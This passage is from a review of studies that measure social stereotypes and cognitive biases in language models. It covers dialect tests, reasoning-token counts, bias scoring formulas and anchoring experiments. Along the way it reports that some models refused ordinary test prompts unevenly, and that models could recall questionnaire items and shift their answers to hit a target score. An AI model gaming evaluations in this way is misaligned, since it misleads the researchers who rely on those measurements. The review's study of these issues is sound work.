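Oldenhof and colleagues also asked people and seven models to rate both varieties directly. On a 100-point scale, people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch, while the models' average difference was about 10 points. Part of this gap arises because a third of the models' prompts told them to answer as a Straattaal user, and with those prompts they rated Straattaal more favorably than standard Dutch. The published comparisons imply a difference of roughly 25 points without that instruction.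 GPT-5.1 linked Straattaal to a migration background about as strongly as people did (50 points against 45), so a model can associate a variety with a group without rating it as negatively as people do.

They then gave the word test to 40 people, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, every pairing fitted the stereotype. The participants had probably noticed that there were two kinds of word and deliberately sorted them accordingly. The test is indirect, because it doesn't ask for an opinion, but calling it "implicit" is questionable because it doesn't necessarily reveal an automatic response.

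For models, the indirect and direct measures may not differ much. Across models and prompts, the correlation between the word scores and the direct ratings of migration background was 0.58, compared with 0.19 between the original reaction-time test and the same ratings for people. Models that associated Straattaal with migrants in the direct ratings also tended to do so in the word test, so the indirect test added little here.

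Models' treatment of German dialect speakers is closer to prejudice. Oldenhof and colleagues report that *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and that these associations carried over into simulated hiring decisions. Naming the dialect made the associations stronger, as it did for African American English in Kondapally and colleagues' test.

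### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a closer equivalent of reaction time by counting the reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers. The prompt lists the names and words that stand for each category. It then states a rule, such as that European American names go with "pleasant" and African American names with "unpleasant", or the reverse, and gives one name for the model to classify by that rule. The stereotype may affect how many tokens the model needs, even though it can't help the model find the right answer.

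The results below are given as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average token counts divided by the standard deviation of the counts. A positive value means the model used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The first two columns are comparisons without social groups, in which the usual association is that flowers and musical instruments are pleasant and insects and weapons are not.

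| Model | Flowers and insects | Instruments and weapons | Race (three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.02 | 1.23 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.45 | 1.84 | 0.15 to 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.45 to −0.32 |

In the first race test, o3-mini used an average of 330 tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype and 522 when it didn't. It also used more tokens to pair old people's names with pleasant words and young people's with unpleasant ones (effect size 0.77), but the effect was below 0.2 in Claude, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen. A test on whether mental and physical illnesses are temporary or permanent produced a clear effect in the expected direction only in Qwen (0.59).

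Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on race, using more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype. Lee and Lai suggest that its safety training is responsible, and its reasoning gives some support for this. Claude discussed whether the task was about bias in about 88% of its reasoning texts, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. In 16% of cases it mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials. Claude's token count therefore partly measures how much it wrote about the test.

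Claude also refused many of the race prompts, and Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis. Judging from their totals, it refused about 79% of the race prompts whose rule fitted the stereotype and 15% of those whose rule defied it. The negative scores therefore compare most of the prompts that defied the stereotype with only about a fifth of those that fitted it, perhaps the ones on which Claude reasoned longest before complying. But refusals can't fully explain the reversal, because it also appeared in the gender tests, where Claude hardly ever refused.

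o3-mini's refusals may be the most worrying result in the race tests. The model refused about 22% of the prompts whose rule contradicted the stereotype and 4% of those whose rule matched it. Unlike a difference in hidden reasoning, this difference affects what the user receives. Its cause is unclear because the rule that labels African American names pleasant also labels European American names unpleasant, and o3-mini could have refused because of either label.

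### What extra tokens mean

A model might use more tokens on a pairing because it conflicts with a stereotype, or only because it is rare in text. Every name appears under both rules, so rare names alone can't produce the effect, but rare combinations of a name and a category could. The test also responds strongly to associations that nobody would call prejudice, such as those involving flowers and weapons. In every model except Claude, calling weapons pleasant had a larger effect than any race test.

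*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible cause of the extra tokens. It reports that reasoning models form an early guess about the answer and tend to write more when their later reasoning conflicts with it. In Lee and Lai's test, the early guess could come from the usual association and then conflict with the rule. This would explain the extra tokens for both weapons and names without assuming hostility toward anyone.

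Bias and rarity may overlap. If newspapers often mention a group alongside crime, the pairing becomes common in text, and a model that learns how common it is has learned the stereotype. Researchers could test whether rarity alone explains the results by comparing equally rare pairings, only some of which defy a stereotype. If the stereotype-defying pairings still took more tokens, rarity couldn't be the full explanation.

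Even then, using more tokens for one group wouldn't show that a model treats that group worse. Lee and Lai did not test whether models with larger differences in token counts make more biased decisions. The reasoning text may also have little to do with how a model reaches its answer. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected a model's performance. Changing the name or dialect in an application and comparing the decisions reveals much more about whether a model treats applicants fairly than counting tokens does.

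### Stereotypes about named groups

Most of these tests compare two groups at a time, but *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (Liu, Bono and Pierri, 2025) covered 240 groups in Chinese society, including 45 nationalities, 16 racial groups, 11 ethnic groups and 7 religious ones. The study collected answers to questions such as "Why are [group] so ...?" from two language models, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, and from Baidu's search autocomplete suggestions.

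Qwen and the search engine produced negative descriptions more often than Ernie did, and the two language models repeated stereotypes to a moderate extent. The models described the groups in more varied ways than the search engine did, partly because the researchers asked the models for ten completions each time and discarded about 72% of the search suggestions, which changed the question or left out the group.

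The wording of the question probably also increased stereotyping. "Why are they so ...?" implies that the whole group shares a trait, and people often ask it as a complaint. A model that completes the sentence as instructed has to generalise about the group. Because all three products received the same questions, the differences between them are more informative than any one product's total.

Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead studied stereotypes about Jews in biographies written by ChatGPT, as Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. They had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 other names and write a 100-word biography for each. They then removed the names and all references to religion and had a different model rate the characters. Because the edited biographies didn't identify which characters had Jewish names, any difference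 in ratings between the two groups had to come from what ChatGPT had written about them.

The model rated the characters with Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likeable. Ratings by people in the United States followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked for fictional characters with similar personalities, the models chose Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone for the Jewish profiles, and Charlie Brown and Bilbo Baggins for the others. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and Mistral.

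The biographies also included each character's occupation and home. If ChatGPT made more of the Jewish characters surgeons or professors, the second model could have rated them as more competent for that reason alone. The biographies would still contain a stereotype, but it would be about jobs as much as personality. Giving every character the same job would show how much of the difference in ratings remains.

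A test that only counts positive and negative sentences, like the one with "We are" and "They are", could miss this stereotype. "Brilliant but cold" contains one compliment and one criticism, so its overall tone may be neutral. To find mixed stereotypes, researchers have to measure competence and warmth separately.

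## How cognitive biases are scored and how common they are

Researchers also test for cognitive bias with pairs of prompts. The control prompt describes a decision, and the treatment prompt repeats it with one change that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answers differ in the direction that psychologists have found in people, researchers count the difference as bias.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, on 30,000 such pairs covering 30 biases. They chose biases that management research often discusses and wrote a pair of templates for each. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates with details from 200 invented management decisions, five times for each combination of bias and decision.

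### From two prompts to a score

One of the 30 biases is "not invented here" syndrome, the tendency to undervalue ideas from outside one's own team. A control prompt might say that a colleague on your team has proposed a new pricing plan, and ask you to rate the plan from 1 to 7. The treatment prompt would be identical except that the colleague works for another organisation. Suppose a model answers 6 to the first prompt and 4 to the second. In its most common form, the bias score is

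k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (the larger of the two answers),

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean the bias found in people. Here k is 1, because the bias lowers the rating of the outsider's plan, so the score is (6 − 4) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33. If the model had answered 4 and then 6, the score would be −0.33, meaning that it preferred the outsider's plan. Two equal answers give 0.

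This form doesn't suit every bias. An anchor can pull an estimate up or down, so a test has to check whether the treatment answer is closer to the anchor. The general formula measures each answer's distance from a reference value y:

k × (|control − y₁| − |treatment − y₂|) ÷ (the larger of the two distances).

Suppose the anchor is 90%, and a model's estimate is 40% without it and 60% with it. The anchor is the reference value, and the estimates are 50 and 30 points away from it, so the score is (50 − 30) ÷ 50 = 0.4.

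Dividing by the larger answer keeps the score between −1 and 1, but it makes a shift of the same size count for more when the answers are smaller. A drop from 3 to 1 scores 0.67, while a drop from 7 to 5 scores 0.29.

A negative score means that the model leaned the opposite way from people, which is sometimes sensible. In the test for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, the two prompts offer the same choice with the options in a different order. Suppose the choice is between a certain $100 and a coin flip that wins $400 or loses $100. The coin flip is worth $150 on average. A model that takes the coin flip both times gets a strongly negative score, although its choices are consistent and would earn more in the long run. A model that takes the $100 both times counts as loss-averse, although an ordinary dislike of risk would also explain its choices. A model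 that always picks the first option scores about zero.

### What the scores add up to

The average score over all models and biases was 0.13, compared with 0.00 for a program that chose at random. Of the 30 biases, 24 had a positive average, but 11 had an average within 0.1 of zero. The highest averages were for information bias (0.54), then ingroup bias, survivorship bias and the framing effect (0.41 each), and anchoring (0.39). Two biases had strongly negative averages because the models tended to choose change over the status quo.

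Information bias has the highest score, but that score is one of the least convincing. This bias means asking for more information when nothing it could reveal would change the decision. In their simplified test, Malberg and colleagues ask the model how confident it is in a plan in the control prompt, and whether it needs more information in the treatment prompt. As described, the test doesn't rule out that more information would help, so a manager could rationally be fairly confident in the plan and still want to see another report.

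In the ingroup test, the model gives a reward to one of two people, only one of whom belongs to its group, and the test is then repeated with their group memberships swapped. Scores ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o mini at 0.63, and few models scored close to the average of 0.41. GPT-4o mini also favoured its own group in Wang and colleagues' point-allocation task.

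To compare models, Malberg and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the scores. The 20 models averaged 0.36, and the random program scored 0.54, higher than any of them. Erratic answers therefore raise this average even when there is no bias, so a model with a lower figure might be less biased or only more consistent.

### The same items with opposite signs

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 of these items to seven newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and collected ten answers to each prompt. Kraishan divided each shift by the full length of the scale, so a drop from 3 to 1 counts the same as a drop from 7 to 5. The average scores were:

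| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Framing | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Kraishan concludes that newer models mostly lean against the human biases, and suggests that heavy preference tuning may have pushed them past neutrality. But a difference between the two scoring formulas may be a simpler explanation. Malberg and colleagues multiply k by the control answer minus the treatment answer, while Kraishan's published formula multiplies k by the treatment answer minus the control answer. If Kraishan took k unchanged from the original dataset, most biases would be scored with the wrong sign. Anchoring would be a natural exception, because its score has to depend on distance from the anchor.

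For example, a framing item describes something positively in the control prompt and negatively in the treatment prompt. A model that reacts as people do gives a lower rating in the treatment condition, so control minus treatment is positive and treatment minus control is negative. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the code may correct for this difference in sign. Scoring one set of answers with both formulas would show whether the formulas explain the apparent reversal. Until someone does this, the reversal is weak evidence that newer models have overcorrected.

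### What other test sets count as bias

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, score single answers instead of pairs. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases, filled each in 25 ways, and wrote every version at five levels of detail. They then classified 2.8 million responses from 45 models as biased, unbiased or unrelated. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased because the first has an 89% success rate.

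Averaged over the eight biases, the biased share ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The range for single biases was much wider, from 0% (Gemma 2 27B on confirmation bias) to 86.8% (Qwen2.5-1.5B on framing).

Without a control prompt, it is hard to tell why a model chose the biased answer. A model that picked at random among three options, one of them biased, would be scored as biased 33% of the time. In one test, a model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates and is asked how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, but a model that had not learned Florida's population could give the same answer.

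*CogBias*, a benchmark by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), combines four older datasets, including Malberg and colleagues' items, and applies a different measure to each. It defines bias as a systematic departure from a correct answer that a researcher can compute. This definition works for ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, but not for the benchmark's opinion questions, which have no correct answer. For the opinion questions, Huang and colleagues count how often the model picks the first option. The three models they tested picked it 77–79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance.

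*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from classic studies of economic and financial choices. One question has two versions. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

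Bini and colleagues asked 12 models 16 such questions, 100 times each, and classified every answer as rational, human-like or other. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the human-like pair of answers to this question, while Llama 3 70B always gave the rational pair. Across all 16 questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were mostly human-like on five of the six about preferences and mostly rational on all ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

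Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B appears in three of the four test sets, which makes it easy to see how little their headline rates have in common:

| Test set | Measure | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | Average signed score, from −1 to 1 | 0.15 |
| Knipper and colleagues | Share of answers that fit a bias | 30.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, judgment | Average shift on a 100-point scale | −2.7 points |
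| Huang and colleagues, presentation order | Share of choices that depend on order | 66% |

These measures can't be converted into one another. A score of 0.15 is an average that could come from a few large shifts or many small ones, so it doesn't mean that 15% of the answers were biased. The 2.7-point shift averages over biases that could push answers in opposite directions and cancel out. Huang and colleagues rank their four kinds of bias from strongest to weakest, even though they warn that the sizes aren't comparable.

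### Larger and newer models

Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size or ability and its unsigned score. In Knipper and colleagues' data, the biased share at first fell steadily as models got larger. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion.

Knipper and colleagues also report that larger size reduces bias by up to 39.5%, or, in their abstract, in 39.5% of cases. Neither description seems right, because 39.5 is exactly the difference in percentage points between 57.3% and 17.8%, the two ends of their range. Those figures come from a tiny Qwen model and o4-mini, which is made by a different company and also reasons before it answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

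Bini and colleagues found that the trend depends on the type of question. Newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than older ones from the same families to answer belief questions rationally. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to answer rationally and 27 points more likely to give human-like answers. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, although the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant. The comparison by size is less certain because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, though GPT-4o's parameter count has not been published.

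These findings fit together reasonably well. Many of Knipper and colleagues' questions, such as the one about the surgeon's success rate, have an answer that a more capable model can work out, as do Bini and colleagues' belief questions. Being better at arithmetic doesn't determine how much risk a model should accept. Malberg and colleagues mostly ask for ratings or allocations that have no correct answer, so there is less reason to expect greater ability to help.

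The same distinction may explain why the studies disagree about reasoning. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, the biased share was 20.0% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 30.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. They write that reasoning models did better only on framing, but in their table QwQ-32B did better on all eight biases. Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions in four model families on Malberg and colleagues' items and found no benefit. The reasoning versions' unsigned scores were larger by 0.031 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The possible sign problem doesn't affect unsigned scores, but these scores include loss-aversion items, where consistent choices produce a large score.

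None of the four test sets reports results for a model released in 2026, so their overall rates may not hold for the models people use now.

### Whether a test for people works on a model

Some tests lose their meaning when applied to a language model. One is the test for optimism bias, the belief that good things are more likely, and bad things less likely, to happen to oneself than to others. Malberg and colleagues ask the model how likely an event is to happen to an unspecified person in the control prompt, and to the model itself in the treatment prompt. If most people think they are less likely than average to fall ill, many of them must be wrong, but a language model that gives the same answer about itself is right because it cannot fall ill.

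A person who has seen one version of a question may remember it when answering the other, so psychologists often need two groups of people. A single model can answer both versions without this problem if each prompt is sent in a separate call. For some questions, Bini and colleagues instead put both versions in one prompt, because the original studies had asked the same people both.

### Questions the models have already read

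The questions in Bini and colleagues' study come from famous papers, so the models had probably read both the questions and the explanations of where people go wrong. That could push their answers towards what most people said or towards the correct answer. All four large models were rational in all 100 runs on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. They may have reasoned well about probability or remembered the published explanation.

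*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), which covered 21 models, found that models could recall items from four widely used psychological questionnaires, understood the scoring rules, and could change their answers to reach a target score.

Test designers mainly respond by writing new material. Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios were new when they published them, and Bose replaced textbook tasks with invented ones. New details prevent a model from repeating an answer it has memorised word for word, but it may still recognise the structure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that rewording exam questions counters verbatim memory, but that detecting more diffuse memory takes genuinely new material. The protection also weakens over time. Malberg and colleagues published their items with a request not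 to train on them, but later models may have seen them anyway.

Bini and colleagues also generated random series of numbers, showed the models a chart of the first 40 values, and asked for forecasts. People tend to expect a high or low value to persist for longer than it does. The large models were close to rational when forecasting the next value, but made the same mistake as people when forecasting five steps ahead. No model could have memorised these series, so their error is better evidence of a bias in judgment than the answers to the famous questions.

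Tests of whether a model has memorised a text also need a control. One such test shows the model the original among altered versions and counts how often it picks the original. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna picked the original more often than the 25% expected by chance, but it did so about as often with unpublished texts, so its preference for the original was not by itself evidence of memorisation.

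### Recognising the test

A model may also change its answers because the prompt reveals what the researcher is looking for. In Bose's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group only when the prompt named the experiment. Even then, its conformity rate fell by more than half, to 39.2%, when Bose replaced the familiar lines with strings of invented symbols.

Llama 3.3 70B hardly conformed until Bose also gave it an agreeable personality. It then followed the group 46.2% of the time with the original lines, not far from the human rate of about 37%, but only 3.8% of the time with the symbols. The drop suggests that the model was partly reproducing a known experiment, which a researcher who tested only the lines would probably have mistaken for humanlike conformity. However, Bose notes that the two tasks may not have been equally hard for every model.

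Describing the research can have a similar effect. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of the biases in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, and told them to avoid those biases. Compared with only telling the models to be a rational investor, this prompt lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20 points on three questions from the theory. The summary may have made human-like answers more likely by describing them, despite the instruction to avoid them.

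### Refusals and repeated runs

Refusals can distort a score when they are more common in one condition than the other, as they were in Bose's minimal group test. In the condition where gpt-oss-120B refused most often, giving it either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality cut its refusals to about 2%. Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

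Test sets differ in how they handle missing answers. Knipper and colleagues' measure counts an unrelated answer as not biased, so a model could lower its bias rate by giving unrelated answers. In Malberg and colleagues' study, the smallest Llama model failed to choose an option in 33% of cases and had the lowest unsigned score. Reporting refusals and failures separately for control and treatment prompts would show where they might affect the scores.

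A hundred runs of one model on the same prompt differ only through the random choice of tokens, which a setting called temperature controls, whereas a hundred people differ in age, knowledge and temperament. In Bini and colleagues' study, all 100 answers fell into the same category for 52 of the 64 combinations of large model and question. Repeating a prompt measures very precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but gives little evidence of how it would respond to another wording of the same problem.

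Bose found that this lack of variety can even create an apparent bias. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, and testing a model for this bias requires a comparison group. Bose used repeated runs of the same model as the group, and nearly all the runs agreed with each other. The model's moderate estimates of agreement were therefore 3.8 to 18.5 points too low. This looks like the reverse of the human bias, but it comes from the choice of comparison group.

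Outputs can still vary at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove the remaining randomness. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find passages in news articles that might bias a reader, queried six recent models at temperature zero, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and averaged six runs because the outputs varied. Malberg and colleagues used one answer per prompt at temperature zero, which matters little for averages over thousands of items but makes a single item's score unreliable.

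### Wording and the order of options

Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that tested eight models for eleven biases. For most of the biases, differences in prompt wording added more uncertainty than random variation between runs did.

Knipper and colleagues' results across five levels of prompt detail show that wording that reduces one bias can worsen another. The biased share for availability, the tendency to judge events likely because they come easily to mind, fell from 27.8% at the first level to 12.9% at the fourth. For overattribution, blaming a person's character for what the situation caused, it rose from 33.3% at the first level to 47.7% at the third. The more detailed prompts also include requests for objective or fair answers, so the added detail may not have caused these changes.

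The order of the options can overwhelm the effect a test is meant to measure. In the memory quiz from *Seeing Is Locating*, GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97% of queries. The researchers put the original text in each of the four positions and averaged the results. Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests, which balances the order over the whole set but not within each item.

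### Profiles instead of single scores

Bose planned to give each experiment one score for how well a model reproduced the human result, but dropped this because a single score hid the most important differences. The study instead reports a replication profile, which describes the direction and size of an effect and the conditions under which it appears. The following profiles are all for gpt-oss-120B without an added personality.

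| Effect | Routine prompt | When the prompt names the experiment | With invented material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Absent | Strong | Weaker |
| Anchoring | Depends on the material | Little change | Absent for known facts, nearly total for invented quantities |
| Framing | Near zero | Strong | Stronger |
| Sunk cost | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Minimal groups | Frequent refusals | Some favouritism | Less favouritism |

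Sunk cost bias is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. An average of the five effects would be positive, but it would not show that two of them depend on naming the experiment and that one never appears.

The evidence for these profiles is limited. Bose tested four of the five effects on only this model, and for some of them used just one textbook scenario and one invented one. A difference between the two could come from a quirk of one scenario. Malberg and colleagues' 200 scenarios protect much better against that, but their prompts never vary in whether they reveal the test's purpose. A study could combine the two designs by running each scenario with and without the experiment's name and reporting each bias separately, along with the refusals.

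## How an irrelevant number moves a model's estimate

The standard anchoring test follows Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. Researchers ask the model whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, called the anchor, and then ask for an estimate. Some runs use a high anchor and others a low one. Jacowitz and Kahneman, who developed this version for people in 1995, set the anchors at about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates people gave without an anchor. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) used the same spacing with 12 language models.

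### The anchoring index

The anchoring index is

(average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor),

where the average can be a mean or a median. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Unlike the general bias score, the index needs no estimate made without an anchor.

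Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6. They asked 11 models 60 questions, up to 100 times with each anchor. The average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34. These figures are probably a little too high, because they dropped the minus sign when a model's estimates moved away from the anchor.

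An average index can also obscure large differences between types of question. For gpt-oss-120B, the median index was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Averaging the two sets would give about 0.5, close to the human index of about 0.49 that Bose gives, although the model was not near 0.5 on either set. People's indices tend to fall between these extremes even when they know something about the quantity.

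Results have varied since the earliest tests. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring in 840 queries, while Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the stronger GPT models consistently followed numerical hints. In a pricing task, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o, 0.06 for GPT-4.5 and no change in the other models. Some of this variation may come from the tests themselves. To show how much freedom researchers have, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) built 2,430 versions of one anchoring test by varying the model, the question, the distance to the anchor, how the prompt presents the anchor and the treatment of outliers.

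### Reading the probabilities instead of the answer

An anchor can change the probabilities of a model's possible answers without changing which answer is most likely. Suppose the most likely answer is 40% whether the anchor is low or high, but the high anchor raises the probability of answering 60% from 0.05 to 0.25. At temperature zero the model answers 40% both times, so comparing final answers would show no anchoring.

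In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured answer probabilities directly in six small open models. In one prompt, a spinner stops at 10, and the model has to answer whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN is higher or lower than 10 and then guess the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the probability-weighted average answer. Each of five questions appeared with the anchors 10 and 65, and again with another pair 55 points apart. The original question about African countries served only as a check, since the models' training data might have included discussion of it.

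Averaging the ten published shifts for each model, and dividing by 55 to get an index, gives these results:

| Model | Average shift (points) | Smallest and largest shift | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 0.41 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 0.13 |
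| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 0.10 |

The higher anchor produced the higher estimate in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only five questions, all about the UN. Current chatbots are also far more capable than any of these six models.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributes compared with the rest of the prompt. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for a guess and the number itself. Leaving parts out in every combination gives 16 prompts. For each possible answer, the anchor's contribution is

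the average of [log P(answer, with the number) − log P(answer, without it)]

over the eight combinations of the other three parts. This is a Banzhaf value, a measure that John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s for the power of voters. *CBEval* (2024) had used a related measure, the Shapley value, and found that the anchor in one prompt, 750, had the second-largest influence of any token.

The attribution results are harder to interpret than the shifts. Valencia-Clavijo averaged each anchor's contribution over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. In GPT-Neo, the high anchor contributed less in eight of ten comparisons, even though the estimates rose every time. This can happen because the average gives every answer equal weight. If an anchor makes nearby answers more probable and distant ones less so, the two changes can cancel, and the average then mostly reflects whether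 the anchor makes percentages in general more likely. A score that combines shift and attribution ranks Phi-2 second for sensitivity to anchors, although its estimates moved least. Comparing the contributions for answers near the anchor with those far from it would show more directly whether the anchor moves the estimate toward itself.

### When it makes sense to use the number

A number in a prompt may be evidence, and a good estimate then takes it into account:

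estimate = w × number + (1 − w) × own guess.

The weight w given to the number depends on how reliable the number is compared with the guess. Raising the number by 10 raises the estimate by 10w, so the anchoring index equals w. If the number and the guess are independent and equally reliable, the best weight is 0.5, which is in the middle of the human range for the index. If the number is random, w should be 0.

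Bose's result for invented quantities may not show bias. A model with no information about a quantity has no basis for its own estimate, so repeating the only number it was given is sensible unless it also has information indicating that the number is meaningless. Bose points out that distinguishing bias from sensible use would require questions on which the model has varying amounts of information. Some of Lou and Sun's anchors were expert opinions, according to Huang and colleagues, and most people would think it reasonable to give those some weight.

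Falk Lieder and colleagues have argued since 2012 that human anchoring can be reasonable even when the number is uninformative. In their theory, people start from the anchor and adjust in steps, each of which takes effort. Suppose someone starts 40 points from their best answer and each step halves the remaining distance. The first three steps reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5 points, and a fourth would reduce it by 2.5. If a step is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by at least 4 points, the person should stop after three, with an estimate still 5 points too close to the anchor.

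If models worked this way, those that reason for longer should anchor less. Kraishan found anchoring in all seven models tested, with average scores from 0.11 to 0.20, and it did not reliably fall as the models used more reasoning tokens. But the test items came from Malberg and colleagues, whose treatment prompt has the model compare the quantity with a given number before estimating it. A model could treat that number as a hint, in which case longer reasoning wouldn't necessarily reduce its influence.

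### Showing that a number is uninformative

The simplest way to show that a number is not a hint is to say where it came from. In another part of their study, Huang and colleagues put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. By their criteria, GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 13% of these questions, compared with 37% in the standard test. The two sets used different questions and measures, so stating the number's origin may not explain the whole gap.

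Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, made a better comparison by presenting the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The two anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and the true answer divided by 1.5. A model that distinguishes evidence from noise should have an index near 0 for the random number and may have a higher index for the number from the reliable source.

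For a number that the prompt described as random, Jhang reports an index of about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and small average indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen3-8B's index was 0.95, meaning that it nearly repeated the number. A preliminary check had found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly. A model has no need to rely on an anchor for those questions, so GPT-6.1 Sol's low index is weaker evidence that it resists anchoring.

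*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals adjusted prison sentences toward random numbers. In one experiment the participants threw the dice themselves, which gave them direct evidence that the number was random. A language model that can run code could similarly generate its own random number before answering, which would be more convincing than being told that the number came from a slot machine.

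### Opening offers in a negotiation

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents bargain over 161 items from Craigslist listings. Each agent had a target price and a random personality. In one condition, neither agent had instructions about anchoring. In another, the prompt told the seller to open above its target price, and in a third, it also told the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

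They measured the buyer's result as

utility = (maximum price − agreed price) ÷ (maximum price − target price),

which is 1 if the buyer pays its target, 0 at its maximum and negative above that. The maximum, which the agents never saw, was 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. To test reasoning, Takenami and colleagues changed only the buyer, so GPT-4o and o1 both faced a GPT-4o seller, while Qwen2.5 and QwQ both faced a Qwen2.5 seller.

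| Buyer | No instruction | High opening offer | High offer, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
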